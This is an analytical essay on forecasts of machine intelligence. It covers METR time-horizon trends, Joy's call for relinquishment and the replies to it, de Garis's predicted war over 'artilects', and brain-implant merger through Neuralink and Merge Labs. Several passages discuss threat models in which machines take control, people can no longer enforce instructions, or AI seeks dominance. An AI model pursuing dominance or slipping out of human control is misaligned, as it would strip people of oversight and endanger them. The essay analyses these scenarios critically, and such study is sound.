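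The horizon has been growing faster over time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 197 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same doubling time, although 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days than to the week in its title. Kurzweil expected computing prices to improve at an accelerating rate, and he may have been right about the acceleration but wrong about which quantity would show it. Part of the acceleration presumably comes from growth in spending, though, and could end when that growth does.

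The figures are uncertain. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. At the latest growth rate, that range covers more than a year of progress. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the figures for how long humans take to complete them as estimates.

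The tasks are also easier to score than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from other work: a computer can mark every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes severely. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were slow, every horizon is too long, but the doubling time would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks.

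METR has tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when checking an answer takes months, as it does with the choice of a research direction.

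Tests on real work suggest the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. A few months is a short period for judging a trend, and Naam also compares 80% success on messy work with extrapolations from tidy tasks. But his argument is a good reason not to assume that the 27-hour figure applies to every job.

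### From longer tasks to merger or succession

In their trend arguments, Moravec and Kurzweil had to assume that a computer as powerful as a brain would soon be as capable as one. METR's time horizon avoids this assumption because it can be charted without estimating the brain's power or explaining how the brain works.

Using METR's trend to date human-level machines still requires choosing a threshold. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, models whose limit doubles every 3.6 months would go from 27-hour tasks to a year's work in the autumn of 2028 and to a 40-year career in the spring of 2030. At METR's older rate of one doubling every 197 days, the dates would be early 2030 and early 2033. As with estimates of the brain, a huge disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only a few years. But nobody has shown that machines would match human intelligence at either threshold. Many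 people could not do the tasks in METR's set at all, yet they manage other things, such as raising children, that it does not include.

The chart makes merger look slightly less likely. At the rate it shows, ten more doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take only three years, and companies would struggle to develop a brain implant and test it on people in that time. Jaan Tallinn compared this situation to a train moving too fast to board. The chart doesn't show whether nanobots or uploading will work.

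METR's time horizon is better evidence for succession, because machines could hardly become the leading form of intelligence without being able to do long and difficult work. But somebody at METR chooses each task, gives it to the model and decides what counts as success. A model could reach a horizon of forty years under those conditions and still have no control over what it works on. For machines to succeed humanity, people would also have to stop setting the tasks, by choice or because they could no longer enforce their instructions. The time horizon doesn't measure how likely that is.

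## Bill Joy and Hugo de Garis: the same forecast seen as a danger

People might also stop setting tasks for the machines without ever deciding to. In 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, read a passage describing this in a preprint of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It said that people could let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until nobody understood the system well enough to take it back and switching it off would be suicidal. It added that if a small elite kept control of the machines, it would have no further use for everyone else. Kurzweil reveals on the next page that he is quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning.

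In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) accepted most of what Kurzweil and Moravec predicted and was horrified by it. Kurzweil had convinced him that robots as intelligent as people could arrive soon, and Moravec's *Robot* gave him a reason to expect the worst. Moravec writes that when the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argues that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Moravec thought taxes could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, but Joy called the scenario a textbook dystopia.

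Joy had helped design three microprocessors, and until 1999 he thought Moore's law might end around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, changed his mind. He now expected that by 2030 manufacturers could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A millionfold increase in thirty years requires twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. Price-performance has since kept up with that rate, without molecular electronics.

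Joy disagreed with Kurzweil and Moravec about whether anyone should want the result. He thought that people who moved into machines would probably not remain themselves, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He had also learned from years of struggling to make software reliable that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. Joy was alarmed that Kurzweil, who admitted to a reputation for optimism, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

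### Technologies that copy themselves

Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots, because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but such things could keep multiplying. If a device built one copy of itself every hour, and each copy did the same, there would be about 17 million of them after a day. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had warned that tough artificial bacteria might reduce the biosphere to dust within days, an accident that nanotechnologists call "grey goo".

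The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century generally needed rare materials, secret information or large facilities, so mostly governments made them. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which anyone can copy, and he expected companies to develop them for profit. One person might then be able to do as much damage as a state. He thought a breakthrough to Drexler's "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one.

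Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He saw problems with two alternatives. People could leave for space, but most would have to stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Engineers could build defences, such as the immune system of tiny machines that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself.

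Joy took biological weapons as his precedent. The United States had unilaterally given up its programme because it reasoned that such weapons were hard to create but, once created, would be easy for terrorists or hostile states to copy. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

### Kurzweil's reply

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real. He had often defended Joy in public against critics who thought the technologies were impossible, and who he said were assuming that progress would continue at its present pace. But he rejected broad relinquishment as the remedy. He argued that it would mean telling millions of people with cancer that researchers were cancelling their treatments in case someone misused the same techniques, and that it would be "economic suicide" for a country or company in a competitive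 world.

Kurzweil thought it impossible to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because miniaturisation in many unconnected projects leads to it. His alternative, fine-grained relinquishment, would include a ban on devices that carry their own instructions for copying themselves. In nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a nanobot has to get these instructions from a central server, so whoever runs the server can stop it from multiplying. This would help prevent accidents, but someone who wanted a weapon would leave the safeguard out.

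Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up with self-copying threats. He estimated that viruses do far less than 0.1% as much damage as computers do good, and he expected people to defend themselves much more vigorously against anything deadly. But software engineers learn to stop a new virus largely by studying machines it has already infected, and the owners can restore those machines from a backup. The same trial and error with an engineered plague would kill people, and there might be no second chance to stop grey goo.

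### Enforcement and lost benefits

Joy admitted that relinquishment would need inspections on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test by its radioactivity, but a laboratory that makes medicines can also make pathogens, so inspectors would have to look inside private companies. Joy expected strong resistance from people worried about privacy and trade secrets. He hoped that scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

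The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, replied that nobody could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world, and that trying to force them would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. He pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons, but that example supports Joy's argument at least as much, since only nine countries have them though many more could build them.

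Joy's precedent, the ban on biological weapons, is weaker than he thought. The 1972 convention has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Governments also want AI far more than they ever wanted biological weapons, and the United States gave up relatively little when it renounced them, because it still had nuclear weapons.

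Kurzweil's narrower ban might be even harder to police. Joy noted that verification is more difficult the more forbidden work resembles permitted work, and it is harder to tell a forbidden nanobot from a permitted one than to tell whether a laboratory is making nanobots at all. Kurzweil accepted that the police would need computer-assisted surveillance, so his plan doesn't avoid the loss of privacy that makes Joy's unattractive.

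Kurzweil's point about lost benefits is a strong argument against giving up a whole field for ever, but a weaker one against delay. If a cancer treatment arrives twenty years late, many people die, but extinction would kill everyone, including the patients. The choice depends on how large the risk is, which neither man could measure, and on how much delay would reduce it. In a letter in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil himself defended fine-grained relinquishment, arguing that it would give people more time to develop defences.

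Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, rejected both Joy's remedy and his forecast. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as saying that people still can't tell whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge technologies in advance. But if people can't judge a technology in advance, they also have no grounds for assuming it is safe. Dertouzos also said that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter. Computers have since become much smarter, partly because faster chips allowed developers to train larger models.

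### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000, Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy spoke at a public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised it. The announcement, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart, 2000), describes the scenarios in Kurzweil's and Moravec's latest books as surrealistic and often shocking, but states that the books are not the work of crackpots. The fourth main speaker was John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions to problems. Merkle, Kevin Kelly, the astronomer Frank Drake and the computer scientist John Koza joined them on the panel.

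According to Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a report by one of the 700 to 800 people in the audience, Hofstadter's real question was "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093, 2493 or any other year that rhymes. A forecast alone can't answer this, because the answer also depends on which future beings people today would accept as "we". Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel with people already open to the idea that machines could be conscious, because he did not want a debate about it. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reports that nobody on the panel seemed to expect Moore's law to stop holding, but their agreement is less impressive given how Hofstadter chose them.

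The speakers disagreed about timing. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Holland thought software was improving far more slowly than hardware. Koza multiplied 10¹² connections in the brain by 1,000 operations a second to get 10¹⁵ operations, which he called a "brain-second". His evolving programs had begun to match human results, such as patented circuit designs, with one to three brain-seconds of computing. He thought evolving a whole mind would take vastly more.

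They also disagreed about relinquishment, and Joy had little support. Merkle said that people who don't research a technology won't understand it, that bad people will get it anyway, and that it can save lives. According to a transcript in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec argued from Joy's own premise. If anyone can develop these technologies on a small scale without special materials, he said, the chance of stopping them is "essentially zero". (The AI researcher Richard Sutton has since argued that succession is inevitable for similar reasons.) Moravec expected society to develop defences by trial and error, with a thousand people working against a new disease for each one who had helped to create it. He added that people could escape diseases altogether by becoming non-biological.

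Holland wanted organisations to discuss and regulate the dangers, as he thought people had done with nuclear weapons, so that nobody made an unrecoverable mistake. This answers Joy better than Moravec's trial and error, which only works if people survive the errors. Kelly thought that many kinds of machine intelligence would make humans freer without replacing them. Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software, but half an hour later he conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive.

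### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected this disagreement to end in a war. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) asked whether humans or "artilects" (artificial intellects) would be the dominant species. He called people who would let artilects evolve freely "Cosmists", because artilects would probably leave for the cosmos. He called their opponents "Terras", later "Terrans", because they want humans to stay in charge of the Earth.

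His forecast rests on an extreme version of the hardware trend. In a 2008 conference paper, de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, extends Moore's law until each atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020:

- A hand-held object has about 10²⁴ atoms, so it could store 10²⁴ bits.
- Each atom could switch 10¹⁵ times a second, so the object could process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second. (The multiplication actually gives 10³⁹.)
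- The brain has 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits a second = 10¹⁶ bits a second.
- The object would therefore be about 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, times as fast as a brain.

This has not happened. Even a 100-terabyte drive stores only 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, about a billion times fewer than de Garis's object. He was also applying Moore's law, which describes flat chips, to solid blocks of atoms. He said these blocks would explode from their own heat unless engineers learnt to compute without producing any. But the war he forecast depends only on enough people believing that machines are about to overtake them, so it could happen without machines this powerful.

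A draft of his book *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) describes how the conflict might develop. Household robots get cleverer every year, and their owners begin to wonder how clever the manufacturers will let them become. Extremists sabotage the companies and assassinate their chiefs. Then a machine does something terrible, perhaps poisoning its owners, and the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry resist, and Cosmists go underground or set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company. The Terrans have to strike before anyone finishes an artilect, since they could not defeat one afterwards, and the Cosmists, knowing this, arm themselves.

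De Garis thinks merger would make matters worse. A computer the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the capacity of a brain, so Terrans would think that a mother who put one in her baby's head had killed the baby and replaced it with an artilect in disguise. Merger could prevent the war only if all of humanity merged at the same rate.

De Garis expects billions of deaths, which he calls "gigadeath". He got this figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The toll rose 50- to 100-fold in about 130 years. At the same rate, a war in 2090 would kill between 4.6 billion and 20 billion people, and the higher figure is about twice the peak world population the United Nations projects. Three wars are also too few to establish a trend, and de Garis leaves out the Taiping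 Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, as many as his figure for the First World War. Even a clear trend in death tolls would not show that there will be another such war.

De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the vote was usually close to even, and he concluded that the conflict would be especially bitter. People who attend lectures on artilects may not be typical, though, and he predicted that fear would eventually turn most people into Terrans.

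De Garis was divided too, calling himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. He would have been proud to be the father of the artificial brain, but the thought of being the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. (The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz.) He continued his research because he thought dangerous machines were still decades away.

De Garis explains his Cosmist side by imagining an alien who visited the Earth three billion years ago and altered its bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. Beethoven would never have existed, and de Garis thinks that stopping artilects would be a similar tragedy. But unlike the bacteria, humans have plans and children to lose, and can be asked for their consent. De Garis also says that to Cosmists one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings, the same number as his ratio of their processing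 speeds. If worth is proportional to processing speed, then the best supercomputers of 2008, which he thought were close to the speed of a brain, were each worth almost as much as a person.

### What has reached politics

Some of the Terran opposition that de Garis forecast has appeared decades early. Groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI now campaign against the development of more powerful AI. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports the charges against a 20-year-old suspect, and The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes fear of human extinction as his likely motive. De Garis had predicted attempts to kill such executives, but only once people were living among robots nearly as intelligent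 as themselves.

The campaign groups do not resemble de Garis's Terran armies. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. The suspect had posted about 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum, but PauseAI told Fortune that none explicitly called for violence, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

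The Cosmists also have counterparts, among the effective accelerationists and the advocates of a "worthy successor", but these groups have no weapons or asteroid colony. The United Nations has not tried to ban machines above a set level of intelligence, and no major power has relinquished AI research as Joy wanted. A war on de Garis's scale would also need powerful states on both sides, but the governments of the United States and China are both currently promoting AI.

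## Merging through brain implants, from Kevin Warwick to Neuralink and Merge Labs

De Garis thought that putting computers in people's heads would make a war over intelligent machines more likely, but Kevin Warwick, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have argued that people should merge with machines to avoid losing to them. Nobody has built the nanobots that Kurzweil expects to join people with machines, but several companies and universities have built brain-computer interfaces. These devices turn signals from nerve cells into commands for a computer, and some send signals back. Merger through implants is easier to judge than mind uploading because people already use the hardware.

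### Kevin Warwick's arm

In *March of the Machines* (1997), Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, forecast that machines would become more intelligent than people and take control from them. He concluded that people must upgrade themselves or be overtaken, and volunteered to go first. In August 1998 a doctor put a small radio transponder under the skin of his arm for nine days. Computers in his department detected it as he walked past, then opened doors and switched on lights. The transponder was not connected to his nerves, and a card in his pocket could have done the same job.

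His next implant did connect to his nervous system. In March 2002 surgeons inserted 100 silicon electrodes into his left arm's median nerve, which carries signals to and from the hand. *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) describes the implant as a pincushion about a sixteenth the size of a dime, with 22 wires running eight inches under the skin. Warwick (2007) said he had used his arm instead of his brain partly because it was safer.

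*The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) describes what Warwick did with the implant over the next three months. The electrodes picked up the signals in the nerve when he moved his hand, and a computer used them to control an artificial hand. Sensors on the artificial hand measured force and slip, and the computer passed this information back by stimulating the nerve. Blindfolded, Warwick used the artificial hand to grip an object with the right amount of force. He also operated the hand in Reading over the internet from New York, and chose the direction of an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand. He got no infection and noticed no loss of feeling or movement. The team removed the implant in June because the connection through his skin was wearing out.

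Some specialists were scornful, including one quoted in New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002), who thought the experiment was good for the entertainment industry but would contribute nothing to neuroscience. This seems about half right. Warwick had to move his real hand to send a command, so a glove with sensors would have worked just as well for the outgoing signals. The incoming signals are more interesting, because his response to them improved considerably during the trial, which suggests that an adult can learn to use a new kind of input. But grip force is very little information, and nothing in the experiment made Warwick think better or faster, which he would have to do to avoid being overtaken by machines.

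### Musk on speed and Altman on conflict

Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, in 2016. He argues that people are already cyborgs of a sort, because they keep much of their memory and knowledge in phones and computers. In his view the connection to these devices is too slow, especially for output, because people have to type with their thumbs or talk. A computer can send trillions of bits a second, and Musk has compared a computer talking with a person to a person talking with a tree. He wants more bandwidth, or more information carried per second, so that people can keep up with AI by working in symbiosis with it. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes his forecast that implants will soon be "vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude".

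Altman was more worried about conflict than speed. Altman, in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, wrote that superhuman AI is going to happen unless people destroy themselves first. If humans and AI both want to be the dominant species and only one can be, he argued, "they are going to have conflict". He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because everyone would then be on one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, people might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

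The argument assumes that AI will want to dominate, which depends on how developers train it. Even if it does, the conflict wouldn't be caused by a difference in species, since humans have fought each other for dominance throughout history. Merged people could do the same, and they might also fight people who had refused to merge, as de Garis expected. Getting the team that Altman describes would require making the AI care about people, and an AI that did would be safe without being attached to anyone's brain.

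Altman's own evidence is awkward for him too. He says the merge has already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. But in the same paragraphs he complains that he became addicted to the internet and found the algorithms very hard to resist. Those algorithms and their users don't sound like one team, and a faster connection to them would presumably make the problem worse.

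He also expected the merge to come sooner than most people think, because hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially. "Double exponential functions get away from you fast," he wrote. But multiplying two exponentials gives another exponential, not a double exponential. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and the number of researchers grows 1.2-fold, the product grows 1.8-fold every year, and this rate stays constant instead of rising as it does in Kurzweil's equations.

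Altman thought the merge probably could not be stopped, because he believed scientists eventually achieve whatever the laws of physics allow. Human cloning is probably physically possible too, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person, partly because many countries ban it.

He counted very different things as a merge, from plugging electrodes into the brain to becoming close friends with a chatbot. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, the philosopher Émile Torres objects that friendship with an AI isn't a true merge. Torres is right, because the person and the AI remain separate. Torres also regards the more radical kind of merge as a form of extinction.

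Altman's public emphasis has since changed. In May 2026 he spoke of building tools that elevate people. This differs from the picture in his essay, because a tool stays separate from the person who uses it. Two months later, The Nation (2026) reported that until very recently he had made it clear that he didn't expect humanity to exist in its current form for long. But he had launched a company called Merge Labs only four months before his May statement.

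### Neuralink in late 2026

Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a US quarter and has over 1,000 electrodes on dozens of fine threads, according to Fortune (2024). A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot then sews the threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in a swimming accident eight years earlier, became the first person to receive the implant. Vance writes in *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, that Arbaugh had until then used his computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Now he moves the cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

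Most of Arbaugh's electrodes soon stopped working because the threads pulled back from the brain. Musk said 10% to 15% of them still worked. Neuralink changed its methods and reports better signals in 18 of the 20 people who received implants after Arbaugh, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In the first of those 20, 39% of the electrodes worked, or about 400. The company also reports no serious adverse events caused by the device.

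Neuralink's trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. Participants use their implants to browse the internet, play games and make digital art, and one medical student runs his for up to 17 hours a day. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes a participant named Nick who feeds himself with a robotic arm. Several participants have matched the 8 to 10 bits a second that an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse, and Nick exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink hopes to reach 140 words a minute, the speed of conversation, in a trial that turns brain activity into speech.

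On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a "pivotal" trial, the kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will assess long-term safety and how well patients can control digital devices. The company did not say how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the FDA has approved only the trial, and that success would not automatically let Neuralink sell the implant.

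University researchers have achieved similar results with much less money. In March 2026, Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* described an implant that lets people type by attempting finger movements. One participant reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong. Neuralink's best speed is nearly twice as high, but most healthy people can already type about that fast without brain surgery, so neither system would help them.

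So far, implants have given paralysed people back some of the abilities they had lost. This is a great achievement, but it isn't evidence that implants can take anyone beyond ordinary human ability. Investors may have been paying partly for that possibility when they put $650 million into Neuralink in June 2025, at a valuation of $9 billion.

### Merge Labs and the ultrasound plan

Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. Altman co-founded it with two colleagues from his identity-verification company and three researchers, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. The company launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game developer Gabe Newell and others. It was reportedly valued at about $850 million, according to TechInformed.

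An electrode detects only the neurons close to it, and today's implants reach a few millimetres into the brain. Pushing them deeper causes more damage, and scar tissue then weakens the signal. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, Merge Labs' founders explain that ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and still show details a tenth of a millimetre across. They plan to put proteins into neurons to make the cells' activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

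A cube a tenth of a millimetre wide still contains about 70 neurons on average, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons in roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. At that resolution, the device would measure the combined activity of small groups of neurons, which might be enough for some purposes but would fall well short of reading every cell.

The proteins are a bigger problem. The company won't say how it would get them into the brain, but it would presumably use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, one of the founders, admits there is "still a lot of scientific risk". According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the company thinks about its work "in decades rather than years".

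That timetable seems honest, but it is strange for a company meant to prepare people for superhuman AI. Blania began to think about brain interfaces because he expected very capable AI, possibly very soon, and he considers such a device as important as the AI itself. If he is right about both dates, people will live with the AI for decades before they can merge with it.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says AI will also help run the interface by interpreting the user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". This is sensible for a medical device, since the university implant already uses a language model to correct its typing. But the less information the signals contain, the more the AI has to guess, and someone who has merged with an AI would need to know which decisions were their own.

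### How long until the link covers the brain?

Musk and Altman both based their case partly on the fast growth of computing. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has grown much more slowly. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that this number had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* compares this growth to a much slower Moore's law, and *Mutual generation in neuronal activity across the brain via deep neural approach* still gave a doubling time of seven years in 2023.

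Warwick's and Neuralink's implants fit the trend fairly well. Going from 100 electrodes in 2002 to about 1,000 in 2024 takes 3.3 doublings, or one every 6.6 years. (Only 22 wires came out of Warwick's arm, though, and counting those instead would give one every four years.)

Suppose an implant now records 1,000 neurons, one for each electrode, and the trend continues until it records them all:

- 86 billion neurons ÷ 1,000 = 86 million, so the number has to grow 86-million-fold.
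- 86 million is about 2²⁶·⁴, which means 26.4 doublings.
- 26.4 doublings × 7 years = about 185 years, which would end around 2210.

Changing the starting point makes little difference. Microscopes that detect flashes of light from active cells can record up to about 10,000 cells at once, according to *Synthetic Data Resource and Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms*. Starting from there would save 23 years. To cover the whole brain by 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the merger, the number of recorded neurons would have to double about every nine months. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing at roughly that rate, supported by spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

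Neuralink may progress faster than the old trend. In January 2026 Musk promised a new implant with three times the capability within the year, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. If capability means the number of neurons the implant reaches, tripling it would take 11 years at the old rate. A company that tripled the number every three years would still need 50 years to reach the whole brain.

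A new method could also break the trend. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, argued that molecular biology might advance even faster than computers, and that the main difficulty would then be interpreting brain data rather than recording it. Merge Labs is betting on something similar. Its method would still face the physical limits described in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*: any technique has to carry enough information without overheating the tissue or taking up too much room. Recording one bit from each neuron a thousand times a second would produce 75 billion bits a second for a mouse brain and 86 trillion for a human brain. According to the paper, one bit per sample is too few to pick out the signals reliably.

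Merger may not require recording from every neuron. Arbaugh controls a cursor with perhaps a hundred electrodes, and nobody knows how many it would take to extend someone's reasoning. But at the historical rate of progress, recording from even a million neurons, about one in 86,000, wouldn't be possible until the 2090s. The trend therefore gives little support to forecasts of merger in the next few decades, which depend on an invention that doesn't exist yet.

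### Ten bits a second

A faster link is also useful only if people have enough information to send or receive through it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of how fast people produce or absorb information in various tasks, and found that most were about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

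Their simplest example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or ten characters if each word has five. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist presses the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

The same calculation puts brain implants on the same scale.

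| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| University implant, fastest user | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, fastest typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Recommended pace for narration | 160 | 13.3 |

Neuralink's most ambitious published target would therefore let patients communicate at roughly the speed of speech. Meister told Scientific American that if Musk connected his own brain to a computer, he couldn't communicate with it any faster than by telephone.

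Zheng and Meister tested whether the bottleneck is in the fingers and tongue, which Musk wants to bypass. They used a sport in which competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so it takes 65 bits to specify one. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. In another contest, a champion memorised the order of a pack of cards at 17.7 bits a second. Both rates should be far higher if muscles were what slowed people down.

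The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 45 for reading and 50 for recognising objects. Even the highest of these rates is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion or so bits a second that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit, nearly all of which the brain discards. Bownds (2025) reports that Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having endless thoughts at once "the Musk illusion".

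A company that makes brain implants has published a reply. In Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, it calculates that controlling the body requires far more information:

- 14 major groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, need 14 × 3.32 = 46.5 bits for one posture.
- At 10 postures a second, this comes to 465 bits a second.

This treats every position of every joint as equally likely at every moment. Zheng and Meister warn against the same mistake in the case of the typist, where it would mean assuming that every key is equally likely to come next. When someone walks, the knees, hips and ankles move together in a familiar pattern, so most of the 465 bits are predictable from the posture a tenth of a second earlier. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how a few choices can produce such complicated movement. The person decides to turn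 one face of a Rubik's cube, and trained habits, the spinal cord, touch and the cube's mechanism determine the rest of the movement.

Paradromics has a better point about experience. Zheng and Meister suggest that a device for blind people could describe the important objects in a scene in words. But a description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it, so an implant that restores sight should carry as much detail as possible. This is a good reason to build high-bandwidth implants for patients, but it doesn't support Musk's argument, because seeing in more detail doesn't help a person keep up with an AI.

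Paradromics also reports that its device can transmit more than 200 bits a second. That is the device's capacity, and its user still has to think of something to send. Jiang accepts that people might have a faster stream of plans that no current experiment can detect, so Zheng and Meister have not ruled out large gains. But for higher bandwidth to do what Musk wants, such a stream would have to exist and be many orders of magnitude faster than speech, and so far nobody has found one.

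### Would a faster link keep people useful?

Suppose a person and an AI do a job together in an hour. The AI works for 40 minutes, the person thinks and decides for 15, and typing and reading take the other 5. The table shows how many minutes the job takes if an implant makes communication instant, and how many it takes if the company leaves the person out instead.

| | With a keyboard | With an instant link | Without the person |
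|---|---|---|---|
| AI at its present speed | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| AI ten times as fast | 24 | 19 | 4 |

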